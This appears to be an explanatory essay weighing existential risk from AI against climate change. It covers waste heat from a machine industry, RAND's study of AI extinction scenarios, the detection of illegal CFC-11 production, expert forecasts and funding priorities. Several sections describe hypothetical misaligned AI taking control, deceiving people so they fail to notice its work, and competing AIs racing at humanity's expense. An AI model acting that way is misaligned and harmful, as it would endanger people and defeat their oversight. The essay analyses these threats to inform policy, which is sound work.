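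A solar-powered industry would probably run out of land before it made the planet too hot. At 10 watts per square metre, covering all the land on Earth with panels would supply about 1,500 TW, or 75 times present energy use. People would have lost their farmland by then, so hunger would threaten them before heat did. Lethal waste heat would therefore most likely come from fusion, or from sunlight collected in space and beamed down, which adds all its energy to the planet.

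### Shade, space and limits on growth

Reflecting some sunlight back to space could offset the heat. At 100 times present energy use, the planet would have to absorb about 1.6% less sunlight, somewhat more than the reduction needed to offset today's carbon dioxide. At the runaway limit, the reduction would be nearly 18%, which would severely damage harvests. The planet would also heat up quickly if the shading failed while the machines kept running.

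Moving industry into space would keep its heat away from the Earth. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. Zhu and Zhu point out that cooling is difficult in a vacuum because heat can escape only by radiation. A gigawatt data centre at about room temperature would need at least a square kilometre of radiator.

The heat from rockets is another concern. A large rocket burns very roughly 500 million joules of fuel for each kilogram it puts in orbit. If each kilogram of equipment supplied 100 watts in space, it would avoid releasing that much heat on Earth in about two months. The larger obstacle is building the first factories in space, which would need supplies from the ground until they could make their own parts.

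Governments could also limit energy use. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At today's energy use per unit of output, waste heat from a tenfold rise would warm the planet by only about 0.3°C. People could become very rich without coming near a lethal level of warming.

Security is a stronger motive for going further. Binder argues that a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons, and that countries that held back would fall behind. If energy use doubled every year, governments would also have little time to agree. Going from a tenfold rise, when the warming would be barely noticeable, to the 380-fold level would take only about five years. But fusion stations on that scale would be impossible to hide, and turning them off would stop the added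 heat at once. That would make a treaty easier to enforce than one on carbon dioxide, if governments still controlled the machines.

### Would a misaligned AI stop in time?

Lawfare objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If it succeeded, how hot the planet became would depend on its aims. According to Hiscott, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to take what it needs without malice, as people do when they clear orangutans' forests.

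An indifferent AI would still have a practical reason to limit the heat, since chips and power stations need somewhere cooler to send their waste heat. Most of today's chips must stay below roughly 100°C, so they could not run for long in air that hot without refrigeration. But they can work at temperatures that would quickly kill a person. An AI might therefore avoid boiling the oceans to protect its machines, but still make the planet too hot for people to survive.

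An AI that cared about people even slightly would have much more reason to stop before making the Earth unlivable. The Sun gives off about 18 billion times as much power as machines could release on Earth before a runaway greenhouse effect began, so nearly all the energy available to an ambitious AI is in space. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth livable might delay it by about a month. The commenter still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

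The length of the delay depends on how fast the machines multiply:

longest delay = doublings given up on Earth × time per doubling

Stopping at ten times present energy use, rather than at the runaway limit, would mean giving up nearly seven doublings. The delay would be at most seven weeks if machines double every week, but up to seven years if they double every year. Factories already growing in space would shorten it. The commenter's guess of a month could therefore be right only if machines double very quickly or industry moves into space early.

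If several AI systems were competing, even a short delay could be decisive. A system that gave up seven doublings while its rival continued would end up with less than a hundredth of the rival's industry. A system might therefore keep building on Earth even if it preferred to spare the people there, unless it could trust the others to stop too.

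## Deliberate heating with potent greenhouse gases

Waste heat from a machine industry would be a side effect and would end when the machines stopped. A person or an AI system that wanted to make the whole Earth unlivable could do longer-lasting damage with certain industrial gases, which trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined this possibility in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Lathrop and Moon also worked on RAND (2024), a broader assessment of catastrophic risks prepared for the US government.

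### Trying to disprove a hypothesis

Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that his team doubted such estimates were much use to policymakers. They instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

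The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A disaster with survivors did not count. They looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate because people commonly see nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as threats to humanity's existence. These threats are familiar enough for researchers to estimate how many people they could reach. But the choice left out weapons that nobody has thought of yet, so finding that none of the three could kill everyone would not have shown that AI is safe.

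The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens, though the attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

### Why carbon dioxide would not be enough

The team thinks speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either. Vermeer expects people would move to wherever they could still live, if necessary to the poles.

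The physics supports him. At the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, carbon dioxide would have to double four times, from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 4,450, to cause the 12°C of warming that would bring lethal heat to most of humanity. At today's rate of emissions that would take about 730 years, even if all the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. An AI that doubled the world's emissions would still need more than three centuries, and even then much of the far north and south would remain cool enough to survive in.

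Each further tonne of carbon dioxide adds less warming than the one before, because the gas already blocks most of the heat at the wavelengths it absorbs best. The more potent gases are still very scarce and can absorb heat that now escapes freely, so each tonne adds nearly as much warming as the last. According to Vermeer's article, industry can make such gases in bulk, and they stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, would leave people nowhere to live.

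The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team describing deliberate heating with potent greenhouse gases as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

The heating could also be fast. The 15 W/m² that leads to 12°C of warming would at first heat the top 70 metres of the sea by roughly 2°C a year. Harvests would fail long before the planet became too hot for the human body, so a much smaller release could still cause a global catastrophe. Governments might try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but they would have to reflect about 6% of it, six times the amount needed to offset today's carbon dioxide, for as long as the gas remained.

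An unlivable Earth would not kill everyone at once, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, the heat would have to outlast every cooled shelter with its own power and food, or someone would have to destroy those shelters. Few places today could feed their occupants indoors for decades, but people who saw the temperature rising would have a strong reason to build more of these shelters.

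### What the AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction, by any of the three methods, unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing
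- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI would have to meet the last requirement to kill the survivors, because one that depended on human engineers and power stations would shut down as society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

The team also concluded that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. For heating, they reasoned that people would notice work on such a scale and step in unless someone hid it. This is convincing for today's economy. The gases in refrigerators and air conditioners are a fair test, because they are powerful greenhouse gases that leak by accident. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the UN office that runs the treaty on such gases, reports a projection that without limits their yearly emissions would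 reach the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. The limits are expected to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Unchecked leaks would have done serious harm, but nowhere near enough to make the planet unlivable.

Accidents are easier to imagine in a much larger economy. If automated companies leaked a hundred times as much of these gases as that projection, each year's leaks would have about ten times the warming effect of today's yearly carbon dioxide emissions, or very roughly 2°C of warming per decade. This could happen without anyone wanting extinction or hiding anything, if people could no longer make the companies stop. This is conjecture, and machines could use other coolants. Still, the team's claim about accidents holds only as long as people can act on what they notice.

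AI's role in the heating scenario is the least developed part of the argument. The team admitted that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". A government or a large group of people could in principle do the same thing, and Vermeer himself concludes that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". The team showed that the gases are dangerous but established much less about AI, which is presumably why they called the scenario only a potential falsification.

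### How scientists caught a banned gas

Factories have already broken the rules on one such gas, CFC-11, which gives some evidence about whether people would notice. CFC-11 damages the ozone layer and is a strong greenhouse gas. Manufacturers once used it mainly to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators continued to leak it, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster and faster.

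By 2013 the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly. Two networks, one run by NOAA and the other an international project called AGAGE, were measuring the gas at 13 remote sites. Researchers can work out global emissions from these concentrations and the time the gas survives in the air. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that emissions had risen and that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

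Remote sites are good for measuring the world total but poor at locating a source, because the gas has mixed with the rest of the atmosphere by the time it arrives. Scientists therefore turned to stations closer to industrial areas. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by members of the team, reports that most stations showed nothing unusual. On two islands, one in South Korea and one in Japan, the bursts of CFC-11 that arrived with polluted air had grown since 2013. The team used weather records to model where that air had come from. About a year after Montzka's announcement, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Environmental investigators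 and journalists on the ground also found signs of continued production.

Tracing the region therefore took about a year, but the public warning had come five years after the first odd readings. The table, from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), suggests one reason for the delay.

| Period | World emissions of CFC-11, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56,000 | 7,200 |
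| From 2014, during the rise | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Each global figure is uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes, nearly as much as the rise. Natural year-to-year changes in the atmosphere also affect how quickly a gas declines, so the researchers needed several years of data to be confident.

The response was much quicker. Treaty members called for action, and China announced new inspections and enforcement, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with prompting the crackdown. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) is more cautious, saying that the world seems to have avoided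 a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, "perhaps" thanks to timely reporting and action by Chinese industry and government.

Scientists never located all of the sources. The decline in eastern China's emissions explains about 60% of the global decline, give or take 30 percentage points, and the existing monitoring stations could not show where the rest came from.

If "a few hundred million tonnes" means 300 million, the deliberate release would be more than 20,000 times as large as the yearly increase that Montzka's team detected. It would stand out from natural variation almost immediately, rather than taking five years to confirm. Air measurements are less useful for preventing harm, because they can detect a gas only after some of it has escaped, and a gas that lasts for centuries keeps heating the planet after the leak has stopped.

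Unlike the attacker that Vermeer's team imagined, the culprits were also probably foam makers and their suppliers, who had something to lose if inspectors came, and they operated in a country whose government was willing to send inspectors. Montzka said the treaty appeared to have passed a major test. But it was tested against businesses that cheat, and the whole response to the warning depended on a state with the power to close a factory.

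### If an AI were already in control

An AI might take that power away first. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, makes this its main objection to RAND's conclusions in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. On the Observatory's account, an AI would need only enough force or persuasion to end resistance. It could then cause extinction by any method. Replying to a reader, the Observatory added that there would be "no hurry", because an AI in control could take billions of years.

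This changes what the four capabilities amount to.

| Capability | While people are in control | After an AI has taken control |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Necessary | Indifference to people might be enough |
| Control of physical systems | The AI has to gain it | The AI already has it |
| Persuading or deceiving people | Necessary throughout | Largely unnecessary |
| Operating without people | Necessary before society collapses | Necessary eventually, with plenty of time to prepare |

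Most of the difficulty then lies in taking control, which Vermeer's team did not try to measure. The effect on the total risk can be written as

extinction risk = P(control) × P(extinction if in control) + P(no control) × P(extinction if not in control)

The study is mainly evidence about the last term. Suppose that term's chance of extinction is 0.01%, and that an AI in control would cause extinction 20% of the time. If the chance of an AI taking control is 5%, the total risk is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from cases the study leaves out. If the chance of a takeover is only 0.01%, the total is about 0.012%, and most of it comes from cases the study covers. Someone who thinks a takeover almost impossible can therefore accept RAND's conclusion more or less as it stands, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who already expects one.

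The Rotterdam example does not show that taking control would be easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already had soldiers across their country, and most Dutch people expected to survive the occupation. People who believed that surrender meant extinction would have much less reason to give up. Other countries also kept fighting, and the occupation ended after five years. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. One reader defended RAND, saying it had deliberately limited its scope to methods that could kill everyone, and another complained that the critics offered no concrete example.

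That defence works for the technical findings, since nothing in the criticism shows that nuclear weapons or carbon dioxide could kill everyone directly. It works less well for the advice Vermeer drew from them, which was not to halt AI development as a precaution. He argues that people value AI's benefits and that the catastrophe is "highly uncertain", but a study that leaves out takeover cannot show that the danger is small enough to accept for those benefits. RAND has since moved closer to the question of takeover. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes work with Moon, who co-wrote the earlier study, on how people could lose control gradually, with no clear moment when it happens.

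The criticism makes extinction by AI look more likely but extinction by heating look less likely. An AI with full control and unlimited time would have little need to heat the whole planet, and doing so would make its own machines harder to cool. Deliberate heating makes most sense for an attacker who wants to do irreversible harm but is not in control, and who could just as well be human.

### Safeguards that work against anyone

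Vermeer recommends restricting the gases, along with reducing nuclear arsenals and improving surveillance for pandemics. None of this requires settling how dangerous AI is. The gases are already partly restricted under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to the refrigerator and air-conditioner gases that had replaced the ozone-destroying ones. It requires countries to cut production and use by 80–85%, on schedules that end between 2036 and 2047. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). World production of these gases peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

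These limits help before any AI takeover, because a smaller industry leaves less equipment to misuse and unusual activity is easier to spot when most legal production has ended. They would do nothing against an AI that had already taken over.

Monitoring is weaker. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the last major scientific assessment, in 2022, found several controlled gases escaping in larger amounts than expected. For one of the most potent, the emissions that countries report still do not match what scientists measure in the air. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members asked for more analysis of that gap, encouraged countries to share their measurements, and agreed on $695 million to help developing countries comply over the next three years. But the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on how to set up new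 monitoring stations in regions that have few, or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

New stations would help find ordinary cheats even if no AI ever tries to heat the planet. Keeping the networks independent of one another would also help. People trusted the CFC-11 findings partly because two groups saw the same change with separate instruments. If AI systems come to manage such measurements, a faulty or hostile system could distort one network's data but would have more trouble altering air samples that another laboratory had collected and tested by hand.

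## How experts and governments have ranked AI and climate change

Vermeer's team at RAND did not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, but other researchers have, and some have also done so for climate change. The best-known comparison puts the existential risk from AI a hundred times higher than that from climate change, but it is one philosopher's judgement. Larger groups have left out climate change, declined to put a number on AI, or counted much smaller disasters as catastrophes.

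### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change, the same as for nuclear war. The AI figure includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are neither fully objective nor precise, and are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

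In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the climate risk had fallen. Many of the direst predictions assume the highest of four standard emissions paths, but the world was heading for somewhere between the lowest two. The IPCC had also narrowed its range for climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that this warming would exceed 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility, which now looks less likely. People had reduced the danger by keeping emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, and the new sensitivity range showed that the danger had always been smaller than previously thought.

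He saw both reassuring and worrying signs for AI. Language models had been trained on so much human writing that they already knew a great deal about human values, so the remaining problem was to make them care. They were not agents by nature, and he thought their abilities might level off near the human level. But the world's largest companies had begun to race one another. The reassuring points have since become less convincing. Companies now run agents built on language models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

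Ord gave no new numbers in the talk, because he rounds most of them to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much. Some readers think his climate figure was too high from the start. A commenter in *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* guesses that the typical expert would give a much lower probability of extinction from warming, and John Halstead's best guess for existential risk from climate change is about a hundredth of Ord's.

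### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected many more opinions. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated long-term risks and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table combines overall results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the tournament's figures for AI.

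| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament's main questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards such as asteroids. Only the shorter-term forecasts covered climate change, so the tournament produced no estimate of the chance that human-caused warming will kill a tenth of humanity. One reader of the results asked where climate change was, having expected it to come first.

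The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe from the four listed causes add up to about 8%, compared with 9% for all causes, which leaves about one percentage point for everything else, including climate change. Medians for different questions need not add up, so this is very weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that superforecasters saw climate change as a leading threat on this scale.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that months of debate hardly brought the experts and superforecasters closer, and that they disagreed most about AI. The choice of participants may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to humanity. Half the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually worried.

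By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well on them overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk somewhat less weight, though a forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill people.

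In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The ranking of AI and climate change depends heavily on whose estimates one compares. The sceptics' estimate for AI is about equal to Ord's for climate change, but the concerned group's estimate is 20,000 times Halstead's for climate change.

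Individual estimates of the risk from AI vary even more. Axios lists figures from about 10% to the 99.99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which ranks AI above burning fossil fuels. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the risk at 10–20%, calls all such numbers wild guesses.

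### The US government's assessment

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues carried it out at RAND for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. It compares these hazards by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence is, rather than focusing on their probabilities.

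They gave some numbers for climate change anyway. They considered 2°C of warming likely, and catastrophic for some places and regions but not for the world. They put the chance of warming above 4°C, which could be catastrophic globally, at less than 1%. That much warming is practically impossible within 30 years, so this figure presumably refers to a later date. A 30-year assessment therefore leaves out the decades when climate change would do the most damage, but it could easily include the arrival of dangerous AI.

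They gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, calling its likelihood "deeply uncertain" because it depends on what people decide to do. They also found little data or rigorous modelling to draw on. The possible consequences they listed included unstable governments and economies, and people losing control of their future. They also expected AI to make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous. They judged that the risks from both AI and climate change were likely to grow over the next decade, but could not tell how much the risk from AI would grow.

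They also recommended that governments plan for dangers with adequate evidence and fund research on the others. For climate change, governments can expand existing measures for disaster response and recovery. For AI, the assessment marks response and recovery as "not applicable" because nobody knows what the disaster would look like, though it lists a pause in AI development as one way to prevent such a disaster. A government that waited for better evidence before planning could end up most prepared for the dangers it understands best, even if others are larger.

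### Environmental harm among the risks of AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares 24 AI risks but does not rate climate change as a whole. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in a Delphi study, in which participants rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", means at least 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the most severe level, according to MIT FutureTech.

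The study defines environmental harm as damage from running AI and making its hardware, such as from data centres' energy use. On average, experts gave it a 17% chance of being catastrophic if present practices continue, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. With practical, affordable safeguards, the figure fell to 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities (down from 21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (down from 21%). Misaligned AI scored 9%. Environmental harm rose to joint first because the experts thought safeguards would reduce it less. The tie is weak evidence of equal danger, since only 34 of the 272 experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

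A 12% chance of catastrophe is hard to reconcile with data centres' projected emissions. On the IEA's figures, they will emit roughly 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the five years to 2030, enough to warm the planet by about 0.0005°C. The low financial threshold may explain part of the rating. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne does about $190 of damage over its lifetime. At that rate, 1.2 billion tonnes would do about $230 billion of damage, more than twice the threshold, although most of it would come after 2030.

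Some experts also seem to have rated climate change itself. One wrote that the environmental risk was "already severe without AI". Another considered insurers extremely vulnerable because natural disasters are changing too quickly for their models, but data centres have contributed very little to that change. The rating is therefore a poor measure of the harm from emissions that AI adds.

### Why the figures cannot be set side by side

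Ord is the only one of these sources to give a probability of the same outcome for both dangers.

| Who judged | Outcome | Period | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One philosopher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tournament participants, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | Not asked | 2.1% (superforecasters), 12% (experts) |
| RAND researchers, 2024 | Global catastrophe or extinction | 30 years | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | No figure |
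| AI experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar harm | 5 years | Not asked | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

The outcomes differ greatly in scale, as Covid shows. Ord puts its death toll at more than 25 million, or about 0.3% of humanity. That is far above the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe but far below the tournament's, which was about 800 million deaths. Ord says Covid was not an existential risk. For the years to 2030, the tournament's estimates of an AI catastrophe were 0.01–0.35%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in the Delphi study. Much of this gap could come from the different definitions.

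Climate change would almost certainly count as catastrophic by the Delphi study's standard. Weather disasters cost roughly $200 billion in a typical recent year. If climate change caused a tenth of that, the losses would reach $100 billion in five years, enough to meet that standard. Climate change would then rank above every AI risk in the study, even though Ord considers AI a hundred times more dangerous over a century.

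The estimates also rest on different kinds of evidence. Ord breaks the climate question into how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes and how much damage the warming does. Measurements and physical models can answer much of the first two parts, which is why better research on climate sensitivity could lower his estimate. Nobody has a comparable quantity to measure for AI. But the likelihood that warming would cause extinction is also largely a matter of judgement, and Ord and Halstead reached figures a hundred times apart using much the same physics.

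Indirect effects can count towards either risk. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, and it spreads unchecked because drought has already weakened the local government. Willis and colleagues would count AI's part as an AI risk, because they include AI's effect on pandemics. Someone studying climate change as a risk factor would count part of the same disaster as a climate risk. By the earlier estimate, climate stress might add 0.1–0.2 percentage points to a 10% AI risk. Including that addition would raise Ord's climate figure from 0.1% to 0.2–0.3%, so the AI risk would be about 30–50 times the climate risk instead of 100 times.

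Estimates of extinction risk can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. That is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. A Forecasting Research Institute employee thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they were more used to such questions.

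Surveys that ask people which danger worries them more avoid this problem, but they don't define the outcome. Respondents may be thinking of last summer's heatwave when they choose climate change, or of losing a job when they choose AI.

### From extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity

The same people can rank two risks differently depending on which outcome they are estimating. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction, but that nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. They evidently expected a nuclear war to leave survivors and thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to kill everyone.

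Climate change could overtake AI in the same way. UNEP puts the chance of warming exceeding 3.4°C by 2100 at one in ten. Suppose that warming on this scale had a one in four chance of killing a tenth of humanity through failed harvests, export bans and war, and that one such disaster in 1,000 left no survivors. The one in four and the one in 1,000 are both invented, and the first is probably pessimistic.

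| Chance by 2100 | Over 10% of humanity dies | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters' estimates | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters' estimates | 4% | 0.074% |
| Climate change, illustrative figures | 2.5% | 0.0025% |

On these figures, AI is about 150 times as likely as climate change to cause extinction, but slightly less likely to kill a tenth of humanity. If the chance of mass death at such temperatures were one in five instead of one in four, AI would be slightly more likely to kill a tenth of humanity too. With the experts' estimate of 12% for an AI catastrophe, it would be nearly five times as likely as climate change to do so.

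The climate row also covers only rapid deaths, because the tournament counted only those within a five-year period. The 7 million extra heat deaths a year in Carleton's projection would amount to 0.35% of humanity over five years, far short of the tournament's threshold. They would add up to 700 million over a century, but would still not count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition.

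## Which danger to put first

Even a reliable ranking of the two dangers would not show where the next dollar or hour of work should go. The larger danger may be one that nobody knows how to reduce, or one that already gets so much money that a little more would hardly help. The ageing Sun will eventually make Earth unlivable, but no government spends money to prevent this, because nothing useful can be done for millions of years.

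### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

A common test, explained in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, multiplies three factors. Scale is the amount of harm at stake. Solvability, or tractability, is how much of that harm extra effort would remove. Neglectedness is how little money or work the problem gets now. For a donor, the test can be written as

good done by an extra dollar = scale × solvability ÷ money already spent

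Solvability here means the share of the harm that doubling the spending for one year would prevent. Doubling a small budget takes less money than doubling a large one, so, other things being equal, each extra dollar prevents more harm in a neglected field.

80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $6–10 billion a year, and all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion. Philanthropic spending is a better guide to what a donation would achieve, because much of the $1.6 trillion pays for projects, such as solar farms, that investors expect to profit from. The grant-makers listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* account for about $0.55 billion in AI safety funding in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are rough, include some double counting, and leave out AI companies' own spending on safety.

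Suppose that the scale of climate change under present policies is 100 million early deaths by 2100, which would be the total if deaths rose steadily from almost none to 2.7 million a year. For AI, the scale is the chance of extinction multiplied by 8 billion people.

Suppose also that doubling either budget for a year would remove 0.25% of the harm. Doubling climate philanthropy's $8 billion would do this if each added dollar kept one tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air, since the world would emit about 3,200 billion tonnes by 2100 at today's rate. Nobody has measured the equivalent for AI safety, so the same figure is only a neutral starting point.

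On these assumptions, an extra $1 billion for climate work would save about 31,000 lives. The same amount for AI safety would save about 330,000 lives if the chance of extinction is 3% (the experts' estimate in the forecasting tournament), 42,000 if it is 0.38% (the superforecasters' estimate), and 1,100 if it is 0.01%.

The table gives the level of AI risk at which an extra dollar would do equal good whether spent on AI safety or climate change. Above that level, AI safety comes first. Every row includes a 1 in 10,000 chance that climate change contributes to extinction.

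| Assumptions | AI extinction risk at which the two are equal |
|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.28% |
| AI-safety money achieves a tenth as much | 2.8% |
| AI-safety giving grows to $8 billion a year | 1.3% |
| Both of these changes | 13% |
| Starting example, but extinction also costs 80 billion future lives | 0.03% |
| Starting example, but extinction also costs 8 trillion future lives | 0.0025% |

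A donor who counts only people alive today and trusts the superforecasters would therefore be close to indifferent between AI safety and climate work. Giving weight to future generations favours AI safety unless the risk is tiny. But a donor who expects much of the AI-safety money to be wasted while funding is surging could reasonably choose climate work, even at Ord's estimate of 10%. If safety research made AI more useful and so sped up its development, extra money could even do harm.

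Spending on climate change or AI does not necessarily save more lives than spending on other causes. 80,000 Hours cites charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, so $1 billion would save about 330,000 children if the cost stayed the same. That is ten times the figure for climate change and equal to the figure for AI at a 3% risk.

### The case for AI

80,000 Hours ranks loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics as the most pressing problems, with only small differences between them. It moved climate change out of its top group in October 2024, according to its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024). It still expects warming to be hugely destructive and wants more people to work on climate change.

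The argument for putting extinction risks first relies heavily on future generations. For people alive today, a war that killed 99% of humanity would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone, but only the second would prevent all future lives. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* puts the chance that warming directly causes extinction below 1 in a million, and its contribution to extinction risk through other dangers at around 1 in 10,000. Only about 1,000 people do research on aligning and controlling AI.

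This case rests partly on AI risk being neglected, which is becoming less true. The climate page still compares climate spending with $10–50 million a year for reducing AI risks, but grant-makers now expect to give at least 36 times as much. 80,000 Hours also concedes that climate change is unusually solvable. Emissions give a clear measure of success, while progress on AI risk is much harder to recognise.

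Its reassurance about food relies on average yields. Crop yields have roughly tripled since 1961, so even a 30% loss from warming could leave them higher than today. Higher average yields would not prevent several exporting countries from losing their harvests in the same year.

*Does climate change deserve more attention within EA*, a 2019 post written for the effective altruism movement, argues that it does because climate change makes other dangers worse. 80,000 Hours replies that pandemics and wars do this too, so climate change would deserve more weight on these grounds only if it were a much larger risk factor than they are. This is a good reply for someone choosing between causes to prevent extinction, but it matters less to someone mainly concerned with hunger and heat deaths this century.

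### The case that AI's climate cost is the greater threat

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four other philosophers and computer scientists argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026) that any rational estimate of the probability of an AI apocalypse should be minuscule. They see a greater danger in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could hasten catastrophic and irreversible climate change.

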